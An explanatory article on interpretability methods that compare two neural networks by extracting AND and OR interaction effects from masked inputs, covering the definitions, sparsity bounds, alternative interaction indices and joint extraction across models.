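# Measuring How Far Two Neural Networks Rely on the Same Input Interactions

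## What it means for two networks to use the same combinations of inputs

Two neural networks can give the same answer to the same input while combining the parts of that input differently. In this research, an *interaction* is a set of input parts, such as words in a sentence or patches of an image, that jointly affect a network's output. Two networks share an interaction when the same set has a joint effect in both.

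Suppose that two language models read the prompt "The film was boring and disappointing, and the review was" and both predict "negative" as the next word. In model A, the score for "negative" rises only when "boring" and "disappointing" are both present. In model B, either word alone raises the score as much as both together. The models' predictions on the full prompt don't reveal this difference, but blanking out words and measuring the score again does. The table gives invented scores for four versions of the prompt and adds a model C, in which each word contributes its own share to the score.

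| Words left in place | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "boring" only | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "disappointing" only | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In model C, the two words' separate contributions add up to the full score, so the words do not interact. In model A, the separate contributions add up to 0, but the score is 2. In model B, they add up to 4, but the score is also 2. Several words interact when their combined score is higher or lower than the sum of their separate contributions. Model A has an AND interaction, whose effect appears only when all the words in the set are present. Model B has an OR interaction, whose effect appears when at least one of them is present.

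In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted interactions from publicly available language models. In one prompt, the words "strong" and "spatial" formed an AND interaction that raised the score of the next token, "variation", by 0.87. In another, "fly" and "airspace" formed an OR interaction that lowered the score of "rules" by 0.53. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of an idiom, in which "piece", "of" and "cake" together push a model towards the meaning "easy".

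The word "interaction" never refers here to people interacting with a chatbot, or to several models exchanging messages.

### Input variables, masking and the score

An *input variable* is a part of the input that the experimenter keeps or blanks out as a whole. It can be a token (the fragment of text that a language model reads as one unit), a word, a phrase or a patch of an image. The choice matters when comparing two networks, because two language models may split the same word into different tokens. Lou and colleagues use whole words and blank out all of a word's tokens together, which gives both models the same input variables.

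The computation required limits the number of variables. Each variable is either present or blanked out, so *n* variables give 2ⁿ versions of the input, and ten words require 1,024 runs of the model. Lou and colleagues therefore pick ten words from each prompt, after dropping articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words from longer prompts, and leave the rest of the text in place. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, select eight to ten variables in the same way. They point out that the resulting interactions describe only how the selected variables work together against a fixed background. Two models could use the same interactions among those ten words and still differ in how they use the others.

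A *masked state* is a version of the input with some variables blanked out. A network needs a value for every variable, so the experimenter replaces each masked one with a *baseline value*, which is meant to represent "no information". For text, the baseline is usually a vector that replaces the word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the word. Each network needs its own baseline. Chen and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, and could not use the same vector for both because the smaller model represents a token with 768 numbers and the larger with 1,024. They suggest using the embedding of a special token in each model, such as the marker that opens every BERT input. It is an assumption that such a vector carries no information, and a different baseline can produce different interactions.

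The method also needs a *scalar output*, a single number to explain. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the experimenter has to choose one token. Lou and colleagues use the log-odds of a target token, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the token's probability. The log-odds are 0 when *p* is 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, about 4.6 at 99%, and negative below 50%. For networks that classify images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues use the score for the digit "3" just before the final step converts scores into probabilities.

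This choice matters because contributions that add up on one scale may not add up on another. If model C's scores are read as log-odds, they correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73%, 73% and 88%. Each word alone adds 23 percentage points, but the two together add 38 rather than 46, so the words interact on the probability scale even though they don't on the log-odds scale. A comparison of two networks therefore has to use the same scale and the same target for both. Lou and colleagues rank all candidate tokens by their score in each model, add each token's two ranks and explain the token with the lowest sum. This rule picks a token that is likely under both models, so the comparison concerns prompts on which the models' predictions are already close.

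The *order* of an interaction is the number of variables in it. An interaction between "strong" and "spatial" has order 2. The effect of a single word counts as an interaction of order 1, even though it involves no combination. This convention keeps the bookkeeping simple, but a count of shared interactions can then include single words that affect both networks independently of other words.

### What outputs and hidden activations leave open

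*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the two ways researchers compared networks before interactions came into use. *Functional similarity* is agreement between the outputs of two networks on the same inputs, for instance the share of test images to which both give the same label. *Representation similarity* is agreement between their hidden activations, the numbers that the intermediate layers produce. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures representation similarity by scoring from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs.

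Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, as models A and B show. Klabunde and colleagues note that networks can also agree on a test set because its inputs are easy, then diverge on inputs unlike their training data. Comparing hidden activations is not a reliable way to tell whether two networks work the same way, because networks that compute the same function can have quite different activations.

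Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that two-layer linear networks can produce the same output with very different hidden activations. Such a network multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can change the hidden activations but leaves the product W₂W₁, and therefore the output, the same. In one case, Braun and colleagues chose weights for a network that placed items in a hierarchy, and it solved the task perfectly even though the hidden activations of the items traced the outline of an elephant.

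Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They illustrated it with XOR, the task of detecting that exactly one of two inputs is on. They compared networks using a matrix of how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. Some networks that computed exactly the same function had nearly uncorrelated matrices, while some that computed different functions had highly correlated ones. For example, adding a hidden neuron whose outgoing weight is zero changes the activations without affecting the output.

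Activations can still be useful evidence. Braun and colleagues also showed that networks that must tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom and have to use representations that reflect the task. Theiss and colleagues found conditions under which choosing the smallest weights that compute a function determines the geometry of the representations. Without a condition like these, we cannot tell from a high or low representation similarity score whether two networks compute the same thing.

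Interactions are computed from a network's outputs on masked states, so comparing them is a finer form of functional comparison. Adding the silent neuron changes none of them, because it changes no output on any input. But interactions don't show where in the network a combination takes effect, or through which steps. Lou and colleagues' procedure measures which words, present together or as alternatives, change the score of one token, which is narrower than their phrase "internal inference patterns" suggests.

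### Three steps common to the masking-based measures

Measures that use masking differ in their details but follow the same scheme. The experimenter chooses the variables and a baseline value, extracts a list of interaction effects from each network, and compares the two lists. Chen and colleagues apply this scheme to the sentence "A stitch in time saves nine" using their two BERT models, both fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

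The six tokens of the sentence are the input variables for both models. Each model has its own baseline embedding, which replaces any masked token. Masking every possible subset of the six tokens gives 64 states, from the whole sentence to one with every token replaced.

The experimenter runs each model on all 64 states and records the log-odds of the correct label each time, which gives 64 numbers per model. Adding and subtracting these numbers, as the next section explains, gives one signed effect for every set of tokens. Since a set can act as an AND or as an OR, there are 128 candidate effects per model. Most of them should be close to zero. The experimenter keeps those whose absolute size exceeds a threshold, called the *salient* interactions. With ten words there are 2,048 candidates, and Lou and colleagues report that typically 50 to 150 remain per prompt. A list of salient interactions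 would be of little use if thousands of sets had sizeable effects.

An interaction counts as shared if it is salient in both models on the same input. Lou and colleagues also require its effect to have the same sign in both, so a pair of words that raises one model's score and lowers the other's does not count. Some similarity scores count the shared interactions, while others add up their effects.

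The scheme should distinguish models A and B on the film review. The set "boring" and "disappointing" is on both lists, but it is an AND interaction on one and an OR interaction on the other, so it does not count as shared. However, an OR effect can also be written as a combination of AND effects (model B's scores equal 2 for each word minus 2 for the pair), so the result depends partly on how the extraction divides a score between the two types.

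### Why compare interactions at all

One reason to compare networks' interactions is to learn whether independently trained models converge. Lou and colleagues point out that people align their reasoning by talking to one another, while language models have no comparable mechanism. If models still arrive at the same interactions, something else must explain the match. Lou and colleagues suggest that training pushes more capable models towards a common set of patterns. Overlapping training text would be a simpler explanation. Also, not every pair of models in such a study is independent. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, which they tested, is a LLaMA model that DeepSeek trained further.

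Chen and colleagues want to know which learned patterns deserve trust. They reason that a pattern found in several networks trained for the same task probably reflects the task, whereas one found in a single network may be an accident of its training. This reasoning is sound for accidents of training but weaker for faults in the data. Both of their BERT models learned sentiment from the same collection of film reviews. If an irrelevant phrase happens to accompany bad reviews in that collection, both models can learn it, and the phrase would then be mistaken for a reliable pattern because the models agree on it.

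A third reason comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a network into components with understandable functions. Researchers who replace a component with a simpler description have to check that the description does the same thing. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, argue that matching outputs or activations on sampled data cannot establish this, because the match may fail on other inputs. They demonstrated the problem with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They trained a network to read photographed house numbers, then continued training it with a small black diamond stamped on some of the images and those images labelled "9". Comparing outputs on images without the diamond did not reveal the change.

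Interactions extracted from clean images would probably miss it as well. Masking provides more inputs on which to compare two networks, but each is an existing input with parts removed, so masking a clean photograph would not add the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid this problem by computing similarity from the weights, without sampling inputs. Their method requires networks that compute polynomials, which rules out the standard language models that Lou and colleagues compared.

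## How an interaction effect is defined

AND effects and OR effects have separate formulas. Both add a network's scores on some masked inputs and subtract its scores on others. The AND formula starts from a fully masked input, and the OR formula starts from the complete input.

### AND effects

Let *N* be the set of all input variables and *S* a set of them whose joint effect we want to know. Write v(x_T) for the network's score when only the variables in a set *T* remain in place. The AND effect of *S* is

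I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(x_T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of variables in *S*. The subsets include *S* itself and the empty set, for which every variable is masked. The formula adds a score if *T* leaves out an even number of the variables in *S*, and subtracts it if *T* leaves out an odd number.

Suppose a network scores 0 when two words are both masked, 1 when only one of them is visible, and 3 when both are visible. The AND effect of each single word is 1 − 0 = 1. The AND effect of the pair is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. Each word contributes 1 by itself, and the pair adds another 1 to the score only when both words are visible.

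For three words *a*, *b* and *c*, the formula has eight terms:

v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none).

The result is the part of the three-word score that the single words and the pairs do not explain. It also equals the joint effect of *a* and *b* when *c* is present, minus their joint effect when *c* is masked.

The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in 1963 for cooperative games, where v is the payoff each group of players can obtain. Researchers still call it the *Harsanyi dividend*, and mathematicians call the same calculation the *Möbius transform*. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe it as the part of a group's contribution that no smaller group within it can account for.

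The formula masks every variable outside *S*. When Lou and colleagues select ten words from a prompt, the AND effect of "strong" and "spatial" depends only on states in which the other eight words are missing. If the two words work together differently in the full prompt, the difference appears in the effects of larger sets that contain them.

### OR effects

The OR effect of *S* is

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(x_(N∖T)), summed over every subset T of S.

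Here N∖T means all the variables except those in *T*, so the experimenter now masks the variables in *T*. Chen and colleagues point out that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped.

If a network scores 0 with both words masked and 1 in the other three states, the OR effect of the pair is −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1. The OR effect of each single word is 1 − 1 = 0, because masking one word doesn't change the score while the other is present. The pair's OR effect is therefore enough to describe all four scores.

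The AND formula gives three effects for the same scores, 1 for each word and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the pair. The −1 corrects for counting the same evidence twice. It doesn't mean that the words lower the score when they appear together.

Either formula can describe any set of scores, but one may need far fewer effects than the other. For example, a network that recognises sky when at least one of ten patches is blue has a single OR effect. Describing the same behaviour with AND effects alone takes 1,023 of them, positive for sets with an odd number of patches and negative for sets with an even number.

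The OR formula keeps every variable outside *S* in place. An AND effect and an OR effect of the same words can therefore differ simply because the AND calculation removes the surrounding words and the OR calculation keeps them. Fumagalli and colleagues discuss the co-Möbius transform, which equals the OR effect for sets of odd size and has the opposite sign for sets of even size.

### Why the effects reproduce every masked output

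We can recover the score of any masked state from the AND effects. We start with the score of the fully masked input, then add the effect of every set whose variables are all in place:

v(x_S) = v(x_∅) + Σ I_and(T), summed over every non-empty subset T of S.

In the first two-word example, this gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the complete input. The proof that it always works has four steps.

1. Replace each effect on the right with its definition, and treat v(x_∅) as the effect of the empty set. The right side is now a long sum of scores v(x_L), where *L* is a subset of *S*.
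2. Each score v(x_L) appears once for every set *T* that contains *L* and lies within *S*. It has a plus sign if *T* has an even number of variables more than *L*, and a minus sign if the number is odd.
3. If *L* is smaller than *S*, choose a variable that is in *S* but not in *L*. The sets *T* then form pairs that are identical except for this variable. The two sets in a pair give v(x_L) opposite signs, so all its appearances cancel.
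4. If *L* is *S* itself, the only possible *T* is also *S*. The score v(x_S) appears once, with a plus sign, and nothing else remains.

The rule for OR effects adds the effect of every set with at least one variable in place. Chen and colleagues prove that this sum also reproduces every score.

The proof works for any list of 2ⁿ numbers, including random ones, so exact reconstruction is not evidence that a network works by combining words. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) note in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that the AND effects are also unique, meaning that no other set of numbers reproduces the scores by this rule. Two networks therefore have identical AND effects exactly when their scores are equal or differ by the same constant on every masked state.

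### Combining AND and OR effects

A network may respond to some words as an AND and to others as an OR. Lou and colleagues therefore divide each score into two parts, v_and and v_or, which add up to the score. They apply the AND formula to v_and and the OR formula to v_or. The combined model predicts the score of a masked state by adding

- a constant, which stands for the score of the fully masked input;
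- the AND effects of all sets whose variables are all in place;
- the OR effects of all sets with at least one variable in place.

This reproduces all the scores however we divide them. Ten words give 1,024 scores but more than 2,000 possible effects, so infinitely many combinations of effects fit the scores perfectly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a formula of five yes-or-no variables, which can be written with three AND interactions and one OR interaction, or with six AND interactions. The two types are interchangeable for single words, since "all present" and "at least one present" then mean the same thing.

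Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, choose the combination with the smallest total absolute effect. This resembles LASSO, a regression technique that pushes unimportant coefficients to zero. For the scores 0, 1, 1, 1, the OR description has a total of 1 and the AND description has a total of 3, so the rule selects the OR description. For the scores 0, 1, 1, 3, the AND effects total 3 and the OR effects are 2, 2 and −1, which total 5 in absolute value, so the rule selects the AND description. On real networks, different divisions can have almost equally small totals, which causes problems discussed in the next section.

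Zhang and colleagues also allow the combined model's prediction to differ from the network's score by up to a tolerance ε on each masked state. They set ε to 2% of the average change in score between the fully masked input and the complete one. If that change averages 5 units of log-odds, ε is 0.1.

A tolerance is useful because small irregularities in the scores add up in the effects of large sets. The AND effect of a pair combines four scores, while the effect of ten words combines 1,024. Chen and colleagues show that if each score contains an independent random error with variance σ², the effect of a set of *k* variables has an error with variance 2ᵏσ². For ten words, the typical error is 32 times as large as the error in a single score. Without a tolerance, the extraction could produce many high-order interactions that are only noise.

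### How many effects are large

An explanation is *sparse* if only a few of its effects are large. Sparsity is a claim about trained networks, and exact reconstruction does not imply it. Lou and colleagues rely on the theory of Ren and colleagues, who prove that AND effects are sparse under three conditions:

- **Limited order.** Interactions above some maximum order have no effect.
- **Monotonicity.** The average score rises, or at least does not fall, as more variables are unmasked. An individual word may still lower the score.
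- **No steep drop.** The average score does not fall too sharply as more variables are masked. Measured from the fully masked input, the average score with *m′* variables in place must be at least (m′/m)ᵖ times the average with *m* in place, where *p* is a positive constant. If *p* is 1, for example, half of the words must give at least half of the full score on average.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory on three language models, using 1,000 sentences from the question-answering dataset SQuAD and ten words from each. They counted an effect as large if it exceeded 5% of the largest effect for that sentence. The value of *p* was about 0.9 to 1.5. They set the maximum order to nine, which rules out only the interaction between all ten words.

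| Model | Sentences that meet the monotonicity condition | Average number of large AND effects | Average upper bound from the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

All these numbers are well below the 1,024 possible AND effects. Sentences that failed the monotonicity condition also had few large effects, averaging 43 to 80 across the three models, compared with 29 to 51 for the other sentences. The conditions are therefore not necessary for sparsity, and something the theory does not cover must explain the sparsity in the sentences that failed.

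Some functions are not sparse. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network whose output depends on whether the number of unmasked variables is odd or even, so every set of variables has a non-zero AND effect. They also list outputs with random noise, periodic outputs, and OR relationships among many variables, like the patches of sky. These OR relationships are a reason to add OR effects to the model.

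#### The bound in the 2026 theory

Zhang and colleagues replaced the three conditions with two criteria. The average score must increase with the number of unmasked variables, and the increase must be smooth, meaning that the gain from unmasking one more variable may change by at most *C*/*n* from one step to the next, where *C* is a constant and *n* is the total number of variables.

Their threshold for a salient effect is ε, so the number of salient effects cannot exceed the total absolute size of all effects divided by ε. But average scores do not determine this total, because they depend only on the sum of the effects at each order, in which positive and negative effects cancel. For example, if a network has two pairwise effects, +5 and −4, their sum is 1 but their total absolute size is 9.

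Zhang and colleagues calculate *M*, the smallest total of these order-by-order sums, each taken without its sign, that fits the average scores. Their upper bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M / (ηε),

where η is the share of the total effect that survives cancellation within each order. In the example with +5 and −4, η is 1/9. The closer η is to zero, the higher the bound.

Zhang and colleagues measured η but did not prove that it must be large. In language models it averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 for over 96.6% of samples. In image classifiers it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 for over 86.9%. The two criteria cannot guarantee such values, because we could add any number of large pairwise effects that sum to zero without changing the average scores. Calculating η requires the extracted effects, so we cannot use the bound to predict how many there will be before we extract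 them. Ren and colleagues' bound depends on cancellation in the same way.

#### What the counts show

The direct counts are better evidence of sparsity than the bounds. Zhang and colleagues extracted interactions from image classifiers, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model, out of 2,048 candidates for images and text and 1,024 for shapes. Larger models did not have noticeably more or fewer salient interactions. These counts depend on the threshold, so they cannot be compared directly with those of Ren and colleagues or with Lou and colleagues' range of 50 to 150.

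Zhang and colleagues then used only the 100 strongest effects to predict the scores on all masked states. The predictions accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.997). *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports matching errors close to zero on language models. But a close match is informative only when it uses few effects, because the full set can match any scores.

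The R² of 0.997 means that 100 numbers can summarise about a thousand scores, but it doesn't measure how much the words interact. A network that added up a separate contribution from each of ten words would need only ten effects to reach an R² of 1. The extraction also favours sparse solutions, and it selects the 100 effects using the same scores they predict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network does. All these counts come from one research group, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

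### Other definitions of an interaction

Whether two models share an interaction can depend on how an interaction is defined. For example, models D and E both read three words. Model D scores 2 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Model E scores 0 with at most one word, 1 with any two words and 3 with all three. Model D therefore has one AND effect of 2, for the three words together, while model E has three AND effects of 1, one for each pair. The models share no interactions under the AND definition.

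| Definition | Effect of each pair in model D | Effect of each pair in model E |
|---|---|---|
| AND effect | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, limited to pairs | 2/3 | 1 |
| Fourier coefficient | 1/4 | 1/4 |

#### Shapley interaction indices

The AND effect of a pair is the joint effect of its two words when every other word is masked. The *Shapley interaction index* averages their joint effect over all combinations of the other words, giving equal total weight to each number of other words present. In model D, a pair has a joint effect of 0 when the third word is masked and 2 when it is present, so the average is 1. In model E, the joint effect is 1 in both cases. The two models would therefore look identical if their pairs were compared on this index.

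This index extends the *Shapley value*, which divides a score fairly among individual variables. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that there is no single natural extension to groups. For individual variables, four requirements allow only one answer:

- effects add up when we add two models' scores;
- variables with identical roles get equal values;
- a variable with no influence gets zero;
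- the values sum to the total change in the score.

For groups, many indices satisfy all four. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out the extra requirements that lead to different indices. The Shapley interaction index satisfies a rule that derives the effects of larger groups from those of smaller ones, but its values do not sum to the total. In model D, the single-word values add up to the full score of 2 before we count any pairs. So we can't use this index to calculate the share of a score that comes from shared interactions.

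The effects in the Shapley–Taylor index do sum to the total. The index leaves effects below a chosen maximum order unchanged and divides those of larger sets among the groups of the maximum order. With a maximum of two words, it divides model D's effect of 2 among the three pairs. Models D and E then have interactions between the same pairs, with the same sign but different strengths. Tsai and colleagues' own index, Faith-Shap, uses the effects up to the maximum order that best fit the scores. Comparing two models with either index requires the same maximum order for both, because changing it changes the effects.

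#### Fourier coefficients

A Fourier expansion represents each variable as +1 when present and −1 when masked, and writes the score as a weighted sum of products of these numbers. The weight of a product is its *Fourier coefficient*. Apart from a factor that depends only on the order, this coefficient is the joint effect of a set, averaged equally over all combinations of the other variables. Models D and E again match on every pair.

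The choice of definition also affects sparsity. The network that detects an odd or even number of variables has a non-zero AND effect for every set, but only one non-zero Fourier coefficient. Model D has only one non-zero AND effect, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients are non-zero. Two models can therefore share a single interaction under one definition and many under another, even though their scores have not changed.

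#### Functional ANOVA

*Functional ANOVA* is a statistical method that divides a function into the effects of single variables, pairs and larger groups. Fumagalli and colleagues compare three versions, which differ in what replaces the missing variables. If they are replaced with fixed baseline values, the effects for a particular input are exactly the AND effects. The other two average over values from the data, one ignoring the values of the remaining variables and the other conditioning on them.

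These choices can change the result for the same network. Suppose a network multiplies two input values, both equal to 2. With a baseline of 0, the two single effects are 0 and the joint effect is 4. With a baseline of 1, all three effects are 1. Two copies of this network would seem to rely on different interactions if the experimenter used a different baseline for each.

Averaging over data avoids a fixed baseline, but it can give correlated variables an interaction effect even if the network only adds them. Fumagalli and colleagues show that this can happen when the replacement values depend on the variables still in place. Two models could then appear to share an interaction because the same words tend to occur together in the data.

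#### Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang, Cheng and Liu look for interactions without masking any inputs in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017). They define a set of variables as interacting if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one of those variables. For example, the function x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) has an interaction between variables 1 and 2 and another between variables 2, 3 and 4. If a larger set interacts, so does every pair within it. Model D's words therefore interact in pairs as well as all together, although its pairwise AND effects are zero.

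*Neural Interaction Detection* estimates interaction strength from the weights of a feedforward network. Variables can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. For a set of variables and each unit in the first hidden layer, the method averages the absolute weights from those variables to the unit, using an average that is zero if any of these weights is zero. It multiplies the result by an estimate of the unit's influence on the output, computed from the absolute weights of the later layers. It then adds up the results across units and ranks the sets by their totals.

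The method produces one ranking for the whole network, so two networks would share an interaction if the same set of variables ranked highly in both. This suits tabular data, where each column has a fixed meaning, better than text, where the word at a given position changes with each prompt. The strengths also have no sign, so if a pair of variables raised one network's output and lowered the other's, it would count as the same interaction in both, though not under Lou and colleagues' definition.

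## Extracting comparable interactions from two networks

Two networks can have identical scores on every masked state but different lists of interactions, because we can divide each score into an AND part and an OR part in many ways, and the scores do not determine which division to use. Chen and colleagues address this by extracting the interactions of both networks together. This removes some accidental differences, but it can also make two networks look more alike than their scores require.

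### Many divisions fit the same scores

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, divide the score of each masked state x_T as follows:

v_and(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) − γ_T

The two parts add up to the score whatever the value of γ_T (gamma). Each masked state has its own γ, so ten words give 1,024 values to choose. AND effects account for the whole score if every γ equals half the score, and OR effects do if every γ equals minus half the score. Li and Zhang choose the mixture with the smallest total absolute effect (the *L1 norm*), as described earlier. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) uses the same division and criterion to study how a network's interactions change during training.

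The L1 norm doesn't always single out one mixture. Model C from the film review example scores 0 with both words masked, 1 with either word alone and 2 with both. We can describe these scores in at least three ways:

| Description | "boring" alone | "disappointing" alone | AND effect of the pair | OR effect of the pair | Total absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
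| Pair only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the second description, the OR effect adds 1 when at least one word is present, and the AND effect adds another 1 when both are. This gives the same four scores as two words that contribute separately. All three descriptions have an L1 norm of 2, so the norm can't be used to choose between them.

Such ties are common. The effects of all the sets add up to the difference between the scores of the complete input and the fully masked one, so their total absolute size can't be smaller than this difference. If the complete input has the higher score, the total equals the difference whenever no effect is negative, so all descriptions without negative effects tie for the smallest total.

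If we extract interactions separately from two copies of model C, one extraction could return the two separate words and the other the pair. The lists would have no items in common, although the networks are identical.

### Repeating an extraction on the same network

Chen and colleagues tested how much the extracted interactions vary between runs. They extracted interactions twice from the same BERT model and sentence, minimising only the L1 norm. Each run started from different values of γ, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They then counted how many of the 100 strongest AND interactions in one run were also among the 100 strongest in the other, and did the same for OR interactions.

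| Model | AND interactions found in both runs | OR interactions found in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.90% | 16.18% |
| BERT-large | 17.84% | 20.90% |

Chen and colleagues summarise this result as an overlap of only 21%, which is the highest of the four values. With ten variables, two random selections of 100 sets would have about 10% in common, so the AND interactions of BERT-base overlapped hardly more than random selections would. Chen and colleagues do not report the same test for joint extraction, so their results show that the older method is unstable but do not show that joint extraction would give the same interactions twice.

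The test probably exaggerates the instability of ordinary extractions. First, 100 AND and 100 OR interactions are a lot for one sentence. Zhang and colleagues found at most 79 salient interactions per input on average in the models they studied. If BERT is similar, most of the 200 have effects close to zero, and tiny differences determine which ones are selected. Second, Li and Zhang usually start with every γ at zero, and two runs with the same starting values and optimisation procedure should give the same result. The ambiguity remains, though, because a different starting point could lead to another description that fits equally well.

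The total absolute effect is a convex function of the γ values, because each effect is a sum of scores and γ values with plus or minus signs. A convex function can have many equally good minima, but it has no local minimum (a solution that no small change can improve) that is worse than the best one. The two runs, whose results Chen and colleagues describe as local minima, must therefore have reached tied solutions, like those for model C, or stopped before reaching a minimum. Running the optimisation for longer would make the results more similar only if they had stopped early.

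### Why larger sets are less reliable

Noise in the scores also causes disagreement. The effect of *k* variables is a sum of 2ᵏ scores, some added and some subtracted. If the scores have independent errors with variance σ², the effect has an error with variance 2ᵏσ², because the variances of independent errors add up whatever the signs.

An interaction of order 6 has variance 64σ², so its typical error is eight times that of a single score, compared with twice for a pair.

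Suppose the typical error in a score is 0.05 and we count an effect as salient if its absolute value exceeds 0.3. Ten words form 45 pairs and 210 sets of six. If none has a real effect, we would expect fewer than one pair but about 95 sets of six to exceed the threshold. A second network whose scores differed only in their errors would also produce about 95 false interactions of order 6, but fewer than a quarter of them would match the first network's in both set and sign.

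Noise alone can therefore make shared interactions look simpler than unshared ones. Chen and colleagues and Lou and colleagues both report that networks mostly share interactions between few variables, and noise could contribute to this finding.

Chen and colleagues use "noise" to mean small variations between masked states that sparse AND and OR effects cannot describe. It does not refer to randomness across repeated runs, since a network normally gives the same score each time it processes the same masked input. The variations need not be independent, and if similar masked states have similar errors, much of the error cancels in the subtraction and the growth is slower. The formula is therefore a reason for caution about high orders, but it does not measure the error in a particular network.

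The same calculation applies to the random starting values of γ in the repeated extractions. These have a variance of 1, so they initially add errors with a typical size of 8 to effects of order 6 and 32 to effects of order 10. The optimisation has to remove these errors, and any that remain will differ between runs. In the sentence Chen and colleagues show from this test, the strongest effects in both runs had absolute sizes of roughly 3 to 4. In another sentence, for which they list the 50 strongest interactions of each BERT model, no effect was larger than 1.5. Because the sentences are different, the comparison only weakly suggests that some of the starting noise remained.

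### How joint extraction works

Joint extraction starts with two or more networks trained for the same task, one input and one choice of input variables. Each network keeps its own scores and its own effects, but a single optimisation determines all the γ values:

1. Run every network on all the masked states and record the scores.
2. Divide each network's scores into AND and OR parts using the current γ values.
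3. Calculate the AND and OR effects of every set in every network.
4. Calculate a penalty from all these effects together.
5. Change the γ values to reduce the penalty, and repeat steps 2 to 5 until it stops falling.

The experimenter then compares the strongest effects as before. Extraction took Chen and colleagues 27 to 47 seconds per input, depending on the pair of networks.

#### The row-maximum penalty

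We can arrange the AND effects in a table with one row for each set of variables and one column for each network, and the OR effects in a second table. The *row-maximum penalty* adds up the largest absolute effect from each row of both tables, so the smaller effects in a row do not add to it.

Suppose one network has an effect of 1 and the other an effect of 0.8. If both effects belong to the same set and are of the same type, the row-maximum penalty is 1. If they belong to different sets, it is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. An ordinary L1 penalty would be 1.8 in both cases. The row-maximum penalty therefore favours descriptions in which the networks use the same sets.

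An interaction can count as shared even if its effects in the two networks differ in strength. In one sentence that Chen and colleagues analysed, the effect of "rain" in BERT-large was about four times its effect in BERT-base, but it still counts as shared. The effects can also have opposite signs, because the penalty uses absolute values. Effects of 1 and −0.8 on the same set add 1 to the penalty, just as effects of 1 and 0.8 do. Lou and colleagues would not count an interaction with opposite signs as shared, but Chen and colleagues' definition has no condition on the sign.

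#### The added L1 penalty

Under the row-maximum penalty, once one network has an effect of 1 on a set, the other can have any effect between −1 and 1 on that set without increasing the penalty. The optimisation can use these unpenalised effects to reduce the effects that do add to the penalty, which produces many unnecessary interactions.

Models A and B from the film review illustrate this. Model A has an AND effect of 2 for the two words, and model B has an OR effect of 2. The row-maximum penalty for this simple description is 4. But we can also give each word a separate effect of 1 in both models, and then add these effects for the pair:

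- in model A, an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of −1;
- in model B, an AND effect of −1 and an OR effect of 1.

This description also fits all the scores and has the same row-maximum penalty of 4. It has eight non-zero effects instead of two, and the models now have effects on all the same sets.

Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding the ordinary L1 penalty, multiplied by a weight α between 0 and 1. The complete quantity to minimise is

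Σ maxᵢ |I_and⁽ⁱ⁾(S)| + Σ maxᵢ |I_or⁽ⁱ⁾(S)| + α · Σᵢ Σ ( |I_and⁽ⁱ⁾(S)| + |I_or⁽ⁱ⁾(S)| ),

where *i* stands for a network and the sums without an index run over all sets *S*. For models A and B, the total absolute effect is 4 in the simple description and 8 in the complicated one, so any α above zero favours the simple one.

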